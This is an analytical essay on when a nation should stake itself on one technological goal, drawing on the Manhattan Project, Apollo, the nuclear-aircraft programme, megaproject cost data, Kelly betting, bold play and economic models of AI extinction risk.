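# Staking a Nation on One Technological Goal: When It Fails, When It Succeeds Too Well, and When It Is Justified

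## What an all-in national commitment is

An all-in national commitment is a country's effort to reach one technological goal, on such a scale that it takes money, talent or political standing away from the alternatives and makes it hard to turn back. The best-known examples are the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War and the Apollo programme. Governments have also staked a great deal on steel, hydrogen bombs and nuclear electricity, and some people now want the United States to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence. Many of these efforts are also crash programmes, which accept waste and extra cost in order to finish sooner. But a country can go all in at a steady pace, and a single laboratory can run a crash programme without a national commitment.

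### Four tests

An all-in commitment differs from an ordinary large programme in four respects:

- It has one named goal, and an outsider could tell whether the country had reached it.
- It takes a large share of national resources. Money is the easiest resource to count, but engineers or a leader's reputation may be scarcer.
- It starves the alternatives: other ways of meeting the same need lose funds or people to it.
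- Retreat is expensive, in sunk money, in jobs or in political standing.

Few programmes pass all four tests, and the historical cases differ in degree.

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, and Apollo each had one clear goal. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service study for the US Congress, compares them with the energy research that the federal government funded after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The government itself would use the bomb and the moon landing. Energy research had to serve diversity of supply, commercial viability and environmental protection together, though these sometimes conflicted, and private buyers would decide whether the results were worth having.

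The same study gives a scale for the money:

| Programme | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

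Total spending is a poor measure of national commitment. Energy research cost more than either the bomb or Apollo, but the spending was spread over 35 years and never exceeded a tenth of a percent of national output. Totals also depend on what is counted. Apollo cost $19.4 billion in one NASA analysis and $25.4 billion in another, both in the money of the time. Shares of federal spending can also mislead. Apollo's peak share was double the bomb's mainly because the wartime budget was so large. The table's figures imply that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP at the bomb's peak and about 18 percent at Apollo's.

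Share of GDP is the fairest comparison, and even at its peak each programme took less than half a percent. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States' today, the same share would be $120 billion a year. Losing that much would hurt a rich country without ruining it, which matters when applying betting rules such as the Kelly rule (stake a set fraction of one's wealth) and bold play (stake everything at once). Neither programme was financially "all in" in the gambler's sense, so the case for calling them that has to rest on people, materials and prestige.

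The bomb project probably did not take resources away from its alternatives, either. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that people who want to copy the wartime model of research usually cite the Manhattan Project and overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development. That agency ran a much wider effort, in which atomic fission was one programme among dozens.

Commitments that starve the alternatives of resources also tend to be costly to abandon. Bent Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), which draws on his long study at Oxford of large projects, describes how this happens. Planners commit too early to one concept, so they study the alternatives weakly or not at all. Later, with nothing else ready, they commit still more. Flyvbjerg calls the result "fail slow".

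### Four ways it can end

A country can miss its goal, or reach it and find that the achievement serves no purpose. It can also reach the goal and contain the effects. In an overlarge success, the country reaches or overshoots the goal and sets off effects larger than the state can control or absorb.

Success without a purpose is common enough in business. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive wrote it off because it did not fit the business. Public works offer milder examples, such as the Channel tunnel between Britain and France. The tunnel is a technical success and passengers like it, but construction ran 80 percent over budget and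 revenues were half the forecast. Flyvbjerg cites a later evaluation that concluded the British economy would have been better off without it.

The verdict can also change with time. The Sydney Opera House cost fifteen times its estimate, ended its architect's career there, and looked like a disaster on opening day, but few people today would wish it had never been built. The verdict can worsen too, since a weapon may look well contained on the day it first works and much less so once rivals have it.

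Succeeding too well is the outcome that matters most in the debate over AI. That debate often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both are vaguer national goals than a Moon landing. No single event, like a spacecraft touching down, would show that an AI can perform "most cognitive tasks," so a government could argue for years about whether it had reached the goal.

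### Why famous successes mislead

People reason about national technology bets from a few successes. In January 2009 a member of the US House introduced a bill titled "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence". It set seven goals, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion, while the original Manhattan Project had one. That June, the House rejected an amendment with the same text by 256 to 172.

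Such a list has selection bias, because the cases were chosen for having worked. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) explains the error with entrepreneurs. Even if nearly all successful entrepreneurs were great optimists, that would not show that optimism brings success, because the bankrupt ones, whom nobody interviewed, may have been just as optimistic.

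Their target was the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1967, after studying only 11 projects, that it is fortunate that planners underestimate how hard a project will be, because otherwise they would never start. Once they are stuck with the project, he argued, they find that they had also underestimated their own ingenuity, which rescues them. This argument appeals to people who want a country to attempt something enormous.

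*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. Average costs exceeded forecasts in all eight types of project, by 24 percent for roads and 85 percent for dams. Benefits were closer to forecast, at 94 percent overall, though railways fell short by a third. In 80 percent of cases, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Denmark's Great Belt bridge did follow Hirschman's pattern, in which extra benefits outweigh extra costs, with costs 45 percent over forecast and benefits 90 percent over. But *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) argues that such cases are not typical. Flyvbjerg and Bester also checked whether a few big winners made up for the many losers, as they do for investors in start-ups, and found that the losers outweighed the winners. However, only 327 of the projects had the figures for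 both costs and benefits that this comparison needs.

Flyvbjerg has since assembled a much larger collection. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* describes it as containing more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. In a summary of their 2023 book for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and co-author Dan Gardner reported that nearly 48 percent of projects finished on budget, 8.5 percent finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5 percent did both and delivered the promised benefits. By July 2026 the collection had passed 22,000 projects and the figures were nearly the same, at 50, 8 and 0.5 percent, according to the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier in the Project Management Institute article. These figures show a smaller share of projects over budget than Flyvbjerg's 2014 paper, which put it at nine in ten for megaprojects.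 The most likely reason is that the paper counted only projects of about a billion dollars or more, the group to which all-in commitments belong.

This evidence applies less to crash programmes than it seems to. The 2,062 projects are bridges, buildings, bus lines, dams, power plants, railways, roads and tunnels. The larger collection includes NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450 percent over budget, but it still measures each project against its own forecast. That is a poor way to judge a programme whose backers chose to pay extra for speed. The first estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The programme had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much, and hardly anyone calls it a failure for that reason.

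Benefits are even harder to measure. Flyvbjerg and Bester count first-year benefits where they can. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports some scholars' objection that very large projects need to be judged over a much longer period. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with a weak first year tend to have weak later years as well. That is a fair answer for a railway, where early passenger numbers show whether people use it, but it helps much less with a new weapon. The data also record benefits in whatever unit the planners chose, so they leave out harm to everyone else. A project that succeeded too well could appear in them as one that met its target.

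The sample is also missing some cases. Nobody can measure the overrun on a project that a government rejected, and managers of bad projects often withhold their figures. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore think the true record is probably worse than their sample.

None of this entitles a government to dismiss the figures by claiming that its own programme is unique. Budzier's research found that the biggest warning sign of a large cost overrun is people on the project saying it is unique.

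### A forgotten failure: the nuclear-powered aircraft

From 1946 to 1961 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber. A reactor would free the bomber from the limits chemical fuel puts on how far and how long it can fly. The Air Force ran the effort with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the Manhattan Project's work. General Electric worked on an engine that heated air by passing it directly through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney worked on a design that used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the jet engine.

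The engineers got as far as running two turbojets at a time on reactor heat in ground tests in Idaho, according to Idaho National Laboratory. But no aircraft flew on nuclear power, and the contractors never built a prototype. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the total cost at $1.04 billion.

GAO laid much of the blame on shifting goals. Between April 1952 and March 1961 the nuclear aircraft programme went through eight phases. At one time its goal was to demonstrate flight, at another to deliver a weapon, and for about two months in 1957 it had no flight objective. The Air Force had hoped to fly in 1956, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled the test flights in 1953, according to Air Force Materiel Command. In late 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union had flown an atomic-powered bomber. The story brought the American programme more money for a while, according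 to *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft*, but neither country ever put such an aircraft into service.

Experts disagreed to the end. In May 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers judged that General Electric's design could power an experimental aircraft. Two months later the Pentagon's head of research complained that most of the money had gone on short cuts to early flight. Despite these short cuts, an engine that "can just barely fly" was still at least four years away. The Air Force defended the changes of direction, arguing that the goal had to change because the technology and the military need kept changing. That argument has some merit, since a programme that held to its first plan might have produced a working aircraft that nobody needed.

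President Kennedy ended the aircraft program on 28 March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, he wrote that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. In the same message, he asked for ten more submarines to carry Polaris nuclear missiles. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers, but the decision stood.

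By the four tests this was not an all-in commitment, which is largely why its failure did limited harm. The goal kept changing, and the cost, spread over 15 years, was small compared with Apollo's. Most importantly, the country had kept developing alternatives. The Air Force's ballistic missile programme had begun at about the same time, and by 1961 missiles could do much of the job. Cancellation meant losing some contracts and some pride. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the research on reactors and high-temperature materials, which it considered valuable for space work. The government was also left with an $8 million test hangar in Idaho, which it had used only for storage, and an unfinished road with two bridges in Georgia, intended for a laboratory that was never built.

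## When betting everything is rational

Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much to stake in simple games of chance. A player with good odds and many bets ahead should never stake everything, but one with bad odds who must reach a fixed sum often should. A country choosing a technological goal may resemble either player, and most disputes over all-in commitments are about which one it resembles.

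### The Kelly rule

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly of Bell Labs imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do. The wire is noisy, so some of the tips are wrong. Kelly asked how much the gambler should bet on each one.

Suppose every bet pays even money, the tip is right with probability p, and the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run a share p of the bets will be wins, so wealth grows per bet, measured in logarithms, at the rate

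G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Let p be the chance of winning and f the fraction of wealth staked. Long-run growth is fastest when a slightly larger stake would neither help nor hurt, which happens when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = 2p − 1, the Kelly rule for even-money bets. Under this rule, a gambler should stake nothing on a fair coin, half their wealth if they win 75 percent of the time, and everything only if they cannot lose.

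Two gamblers each make ten bets, with a 75 percent chance of doubling their stake each time and a 25 percent chance of losing it. One stakes everything on each bet, so he has a 5.6 percent chance (0.75^10) of winning all ten and a 94 percent chance of ending with nothing. Winning all ten multiplies his starting sum by 1,024, which raises his average result to about 58 times the starting sum and makes the all-in bet look attractive. The other gambler stakes half his money each time and averages about 9 times the starting sum. His most likely result, eight wins and two losses, multiplies his money by 6.4. He has a 22 percent chance of ending with less than he started with, but he can always bet again.

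At these odds, a gambler who regularly stakes more than about 84 percent of their wealth will lose money over time, despite winning three bets out of four. Misjudging the odds is just as dangerous. If the true chance of winning is 60 percent, a gambler who believes it is 75 percent and stakes half their wealth each time will lose about 3 percent per bet in the long run. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that forecasts for public projects tend to be optimistic, so a government that applied the rule to its own estimates would probably stake too much.

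A bigger prize does not change the conclusion. If a winning bet pays b times the stake, the formula becomes f = p − (1 − p)/b. With a 50 percent chance of winning a million times the stake, the gambler should still risk slightly less than half.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It responds to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that campaigners against nuclear power did great harm by keeping the world dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks that science and technology are generally excellent bets. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide were losses, but society mostly recovered and went on to the next bet. A technology that could destroy the world is different, because pursuing it "is betting 100%". If humanity tried ten technologies like AI, each with even odds of going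 well, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance and would otherwise be dead.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumed 50 percent risk. If each technology carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten. The Kelly rule treats these two cases the same, because once the stake is everything, any chance of losing makes the long-run growth rate minus infinity, whether that chance is one in two or one in a billion. Taken strictly, the rule would have forbidden even the first vaccination, since, as Alexander concedes, every technology has some tiny risk of ending the world. He also concedes that a world that never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". The rule is a good argument against casually repeating large gambles, but it can't be used to determine how much extinction risk is too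 much.

It also requires, as Kelly stated, that the gambler can reinvest the winnings and vary the stake. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return.

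The gambler with a regular allowance is a better model of most public research than the gambler with the private wire. A government raises new taxes every year, so a failed programme loses each year's allowance but leaves the tax base intact. Even the atomic bomb and Apollo were small bets under any version of the rule, so the other things such a programme puts at risk matter more than its cost.

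Paul Samuelson was the best-known of the economists who objected to growth as the aim. His *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011) shows that the fastest-growing strategy is best only for people who value each doubling of their money as much as the last. For everyone else it remains the wrong strategy, however many bets they make. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends this strategy, known as the Kelly rule, for investors but grants the point and illustrates it with a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14 percent advantage. Under the full Kelly rule, 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum, and the worst ended with $18. Staking half the Kelly amount raised the worst result to $145 and the number of runs that finished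 ahead from 870 to 954, but only one run made the hundredfold gain. A government that is responsible for people's pensions and food would have good reason to prefer the smaller stake.

### Bold play

*How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, considers a player who needs a particular sum and has no use for anything less. The player therefore aims to maximise the chance of reaching that sum rather than long-run growth.

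Their game is simple. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability p, and the player stops on reaching the target or going broke. Under bold play the player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Under timid play the player bets one unit at a time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, a mathematical exposition that borrows the book's title, gives the chance that a timid player with x units reaches a target of a units:

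((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1), where q = 1 − p.

For a player with ten units who wants twenty, the results are:

| Chance of winning each bet | One all-in bet | Ten units, bet one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | about 12% |
| 55% | 55% | about 88% |

Over a long series of small bets, the player's average result tends towards the expected one, which helps when the odds favour the player and hurts when they favour the house. Dividing the money into smaller bets strengthens both effects. With 100 units instead of ten, the timid player who wins each bet 45 percent of the time has about two chances in a billion of doubling the money. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are even or worse. Timid play is optimal when the odds are even or better and there is a minimum bet.

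Staking everything therefore suits only a player who faces bad odds and has to reach a threshold. Each bet at bad odds lowers the player's expected wealth, so a player who is free to leave should leave. A country losing a war for survival may have to keep playing. A country that would merely like to be first usually does not, because half a space programme or a late reactor design still has some value, whereas half the target is worth nothing in the game.

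A shortage of time can make bold bets rational even for a player with favourable odds. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a player who wins 60 percent of bets and wants to turn $100 into $200. Betting $1 at a time makes success almost certain but takes about 500 rounds on average. Betting all $100 at once takes one round but has only a 60 percent chance of success. Betting about a tenth of current wealth each time is a much better compromise, succeeding in more than 99.98 percent of cases and taking about 45 rounds. But a player with a fixed deadline may not have 45 rounds. The best possible chance of success is 60 percent with one round left, 65 percent with three and about 68 percent with five. Someone who has only a few rounds must take large risks, so planners of any crash programme should ask whether the deadline is real, since it may come from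 a politician's speech rather than an enemy's progress.

A rival's progress can also raise the target a country has to reach. The closest case in the gambling literature is a gambler whose goal rises with inflation, which Chen and colleagues study in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*. They report an earlier proof that bold play remains best in the even-money game when the odds are unfavourable. However, according to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Dubins later showed that bold play need not be best if the chance of winning depends on how much the player has. Countries are often in that position, because money spent on training engineers or on basic research improves the odds of the next attempt, so a country with poor odds might do better to spend its time improving them.

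### Gambling for resurrection

The person placing the bet may also have a different threshold from the people who bear the losses. Political scientists call the result gambling for resurrection. Suppose a war is going badly. If the leader settles now, the country loses 10 points and the leader loses office. Fighting on has a one in five chance of gaining the country 10 points and saving the leader, and a four in five chance of losing the country 40. On average the country loses 30 points by fighting on, three times as much as by settling. But fighting on raises the leader's chance of staying in office from zero to 20 percent, and defeat would be no worse for the leader than settling.

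*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) explains how voters encourage leaders to prolong losing wars. The public knows much less than a head of government about whether a foreign war is wise, so it judges the war by its outcome and punishes bad results. This discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end. It also means that voters sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

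Better information would not remove the problem entirely. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) build a model in which everyone knows the state of the war and leaders care only about staying in office. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and a leader needs support from more than half of a group of backers, who are more likely to give it when the outcome is good. With 200 backers, their formula gives a leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 about an 8 percent chance of staying in office. An even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome for the country but raises the leader's chance to 25 percent. For a leader heading for 0.6, an even gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 cuts the chance from 92 percent to 75. The same leader would therefore take more risks when losing than when winning, with no change in temperament. Their historical case is Germany, whose leaders began unrestricted submarine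 warfare in the First World War knowing that it would probably bring in the United States.

Germany's V-2 rocket, the first long-range ballistic missile, is an example from the Second World War. The German army had been working on rockets since the early 1930s, so the programme did not begin in desperation. The gamble was rushing the missile into use. Hitler approved production after the first successful flight in October 1942, and the regime pushed the missile into production prematurely in 1943, as the historian Michael Neufeld explains in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). Germany built about 6,000 V-2s, at around 100,000 marks each in early 1944, and each could carry a one-ton bomb to a city. They killed about 5,000 people, mainly in London and Antwerp, at a time when Allied bombers could kill several times that number in a night. The Allies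 diverted few forces to deal with them, and Neufeld thinks conventional aircraft would have been a better investment. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (2020), he estimates that at least 10,000 prisoners died making the V-2 or building its underground factory, twice as many people as the weapon killed, and that up to another 10,000 may have died elsewhere in the programme. The V-2 sped up the development of long-range missiles and space launchers by as much as a decade, but this benefited Germany's enemies.

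Hitler faced no election, but defeat would end the regime and probably its leaders' lives, so the incentive was much the same. In peacetime the stakes are lower and the pattern is easier to miss. A minister who has promised a breakthrough will lose face by cancelling the programme, and may avoid that by asking for two more years. From outside, the request looks just like justified persistence. One useful check is whether the people asking for more time would suffer personally if the work stopped.

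### Parallel routes and exit points

The bets so far have each had one way to win, but a technological goal can usually be reached in several ways. A country can commit to the goal without committing to any one of them. Early in a development project, engineers' estimates of cost and performance are poor, and they improve quickly once people start building things. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson argued that starting several designs and choosing among them later can therefore be cheaper than picking the most promising one on paper.

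If four independent routes to a goal each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. Trying all four instead of one therefore raises the chance of success from 30 to 76 percent, even though no individual route has improved. Each additional route adds less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which pursued several ways of making bomb material.

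This result depends on the routes being independent. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that some shared obstacle, such as a misunderstood piece of physics, would defeat every route, and that otherwise each has an even chance. Each route still has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds is only 56 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 60 percent. Four laboratories training similar AI systems on similar data with similar methods may have little more chance of success than one.

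Cost is the obvious objection, since four routes carried to the end cost four times as much as one. Nelson's answer is to carry only the early stages in parallel, when work is cheap, and to drop the weaker designs as evidence comes in. This requires exit points, moments fixed in advance at which someone reviews the programme and can stop or redirect it. A made-up project shows what they are worth. It costs 100, has a 30 percent chance of working, and is worth 250 if it does:

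| Plan | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Commit the full 100 at the start | −25 |
| Spend 20 on one route, learn whether it works, then spend the other 80 only if it does | +31 |
| Do the same with two routes, finishing only one | +47 |
| With three routes | +52 |
| With four routes | +49 |

Adding one exit point turns the same technology, at the same odds, from a bad investment into a good one, because seven times out of ten the government loses 20 instead of 100. Adding a second and third route helps further. A fourth costs slightly more than it brings in, unless success is worth more than about 274. When the goal is more valuable, a government should start more routes rather than put all its money on the most promising one.

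Real reviews are less reliable than this. An early test seldom settles whether a design will work, and a programme in a hurry may have to build the factory before the tests are complete. Much of a crash programme's spending goes on this overlap. It can be sensible when delay would do serious harm, but it uses up the money that an exit point would have saved.

Exit points also fail when nobody wants to use them. The American nuclear aircraft programme continued past several points where it could have stopped, until Kennedy cancelled it nine weeks into his presidency. He had not started the programme and had little to lose by ending it. The leaders Goemans and Fey describe would have found that much harder. A government that wants to be able to stop should give the decision to people who did not make the original promise, keep an alternative in development so that stopping does not leave the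 country with nothing, and write down beforehand what result would count as failure.

### Bets that include extinction

An exit point has to come before the irreversible part of the bet. This is easy for most technologies, because a bad reactor or rocket can be scrapped after it fails. Some people think advanced AI could kill everyone, and then nobody could review the decision afterwards. The Kelly rule does not help decide whether to accept such a risk, so economists have used models that put a value on both income and survival.

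The Stanford economist Charles Jones published the best-known model in 2024, in *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*. In its simplest form, running AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of human extinction. Society must decide how long to run AI before stopping, after which it keeps the gains and faces no further danger.

Jones's answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, usually written γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones also values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, based on evidence of what Americans pay to avoid fatal risks.

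The rest follows from comparing gains with losses. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and costs 1 percent of everything that makes life worth living. It is worth it as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. As people get richer a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to goods, and at some point they should stop:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption when it stops | Total extinction risk accepted |
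|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls from one in three to one in fifty depending on the shape of the curve, because when γ is above 1, consumption can make a life only so good. On the same figures, in a single take-it-or-leave-it choice, people with γ = 2 would accept at most a 14 percent chance of extinction in return for unlimited consumption, and people with γ = 3 about 8 percent. With γ = 1 there is no such limit, and they would accept any risk short of certainty. Many economists think γ is above 1, which favours caution. The result also depends on the annual risk. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, a year of AI would be worthwhile only while a year of life was worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so at that risk society should not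 start.

When Jones extends the model to an AI that also cures diseases and lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises sharply. This is because a person's extra decades need not be worth less than the earlier ones, in the way that a second car is worth less than the first. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, someone who valued each year equally would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death in exchange.

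*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a good case against assuming that stopping is safe. It points out that dangerous technologies already exist, so a society that stagnates continues to run the risks it has. Growth can shorten the dangerous period by producing safety technology sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for it. In the paper's model, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This supports speeding up AI itself only if AI reduces the other dangers by more than it adds, and the model is too general to settle whether it does.

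Jones later concluded, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year could be justified even if people cared nothing for future generations. That is about $300 billion a year in today's American economy, and more than twice the share of GDP that Apollo took at its peak. So on fairly ordinary economic assumptions, there is a case for spending on AI safety at the scale of an all-in national commitment.

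The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject, reached a less cautious conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, in this case old age and disease. He considers only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe were above 97 percent.

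Even so, they should not necessarily go ahead at once. If research is making superintelligence safer, waiting improves the odds, but people die in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly three-quarters of one percent. Ignoring the value of an extra year of ordinary life, a year's delay benefits the present population if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than that proportion. If the chance is 80 percent, it would need to rise by about 0.6 of a percentage point. Early safety work might well achieve that, but later work might not. Bostrom also accounts for discounting, quality of life and priority for the worst off, and finds that in many cases it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

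The 97 percent figure does not show that a government could reasonably run that risk. It follows almost entirely from the 1,400 years, and a superintelligence that people controlled might still fail to deliver them, or deliver them only to some. Medicine might also make progress against ageing without superintelligence. The largest omission is everyone not yet born. Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted them, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how heavily the acceptable risk depends on whose lives are counted.

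Jones's stopping time and Bostrom's pause also assume a decision-maker who can stop. In models where several states race, each may accept more risk than it would alone. Bostrom's pause comes when the technology is most valuable and the pressure to use it is greatest, so it would need an exit point that the people in charge could not easily ignore.

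## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

In 1942, the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, mainly because its leaders feared that Germany would have one first. Germany was not building one, and it had surrendered by the time American scientists tested theirs in July 1945. The project's managers guarded well against the failure of any one technical approach, but they hardly examined the reason for building a bomb.

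### The fear of a German bomb

By 1939 physicists in several countries knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons that could split others. A bomb would need the rare form uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, but at first nobody knew how much uranium-235 it would take. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that the amount was small enough for an aircraft to carry. A British committee codenamed MAUD took up their work, and its draft report reached Washington in July 1941. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, the committee estimated that ten kilograms would be enough. The principle was right, although the Hiroshima bomb needed several times that amount.

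Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. In late November, Bush sent him a supporting report from the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, and by then Bush had put people in charge of the engineering, according to the Nuclear Museum.

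The evidence about Germany was thin. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, the chemist James Conant, Bush's closest colleague on the project, knew in May 1942 that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, which is useful in reactors. Reports since 1940 had placed German scientists at work on the problem, and intercepted instructions to German agents in America showed an interest in atomic weapons. None of this revealed a bomb programme. Conant relied more on the inference that the Germans, having started in 1939 with the same facts as everyone else, might be as much as a year ahead. He also argued that the Germans would probably succeed eventually because several methods now looked likely to work, which meant that American progress in the laboratory made the German threat look greater.

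The Germans also judged their enemies by themselves, and reached the opposite conclusion. By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, believed that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. He thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) reports that the Nazi leadership accepted this view. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, settled for a small reactor project and put his resources into the V-2 rocket. The whole wartime nuclear programme had a budget of about 10 million marks, a two-hundredth of what the V-2 cost, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

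Historians still argue about how hard the Germans tried. Mark Walker, the leading specialist, thinks they did what they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany had no failed bomb programme because it never started one, and that its scientists never understood the weapon as well as Frisch and Peierls had in 1940. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, adds that Heisenberg was relieved to escape a moral choice. That claim needs caution because, as Reed (2025) notes in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the captured physicists began putting together a story of principled restraint once they heard about Hiroshima.

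The fear of a German bomb was still reasonable in 1942. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, though even then the chance was small. American leaders could not know that it was already too late for Germany to do this. If Germany was a year ahead, they faced a deadline and had good reason to take a large gamble.

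### Four routes to one bomb

Conant met the heads of the research programmes on 23 May 1942. They had four ways of making bomb material and did not agree on which was best. Three would separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the fourth would make plutonium, a new element that splits easily, as uranium-235 does. Conant could back one and risk having no bomb, or back all four at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

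He recommended all four. His main reason was speed, but he also admitted to Bush that if he turned anyone down, some "disheartened and discontented people" might take their case to the country's top physicists or the public. On 17 June Roosevelt approved the plan after asking one important question, which was whether Bush had the money. The approval set no conditions for stopping the work.

The army took over that summer, and in September General Leslie Groves took command. The list of routes changed as the work went on:

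| Route | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply | Production began in November 1943, very inefficiently |
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through membranes with millions of tiny holes, and lighter molecules get through slightly more often | Trouble making the membranes delayed the start until January 1945 |
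| Centrifuge | Spinning the gas pushes heavier molecules outwards | Conant called it the "weakest horse" in October 1942, and Groves ended the research in late 1943 |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules drift towards the hot side of a tube | Groves added it in mid-1944 |
| Plutonium | A reactor turns common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract | The first large reactor started in September 1944 |

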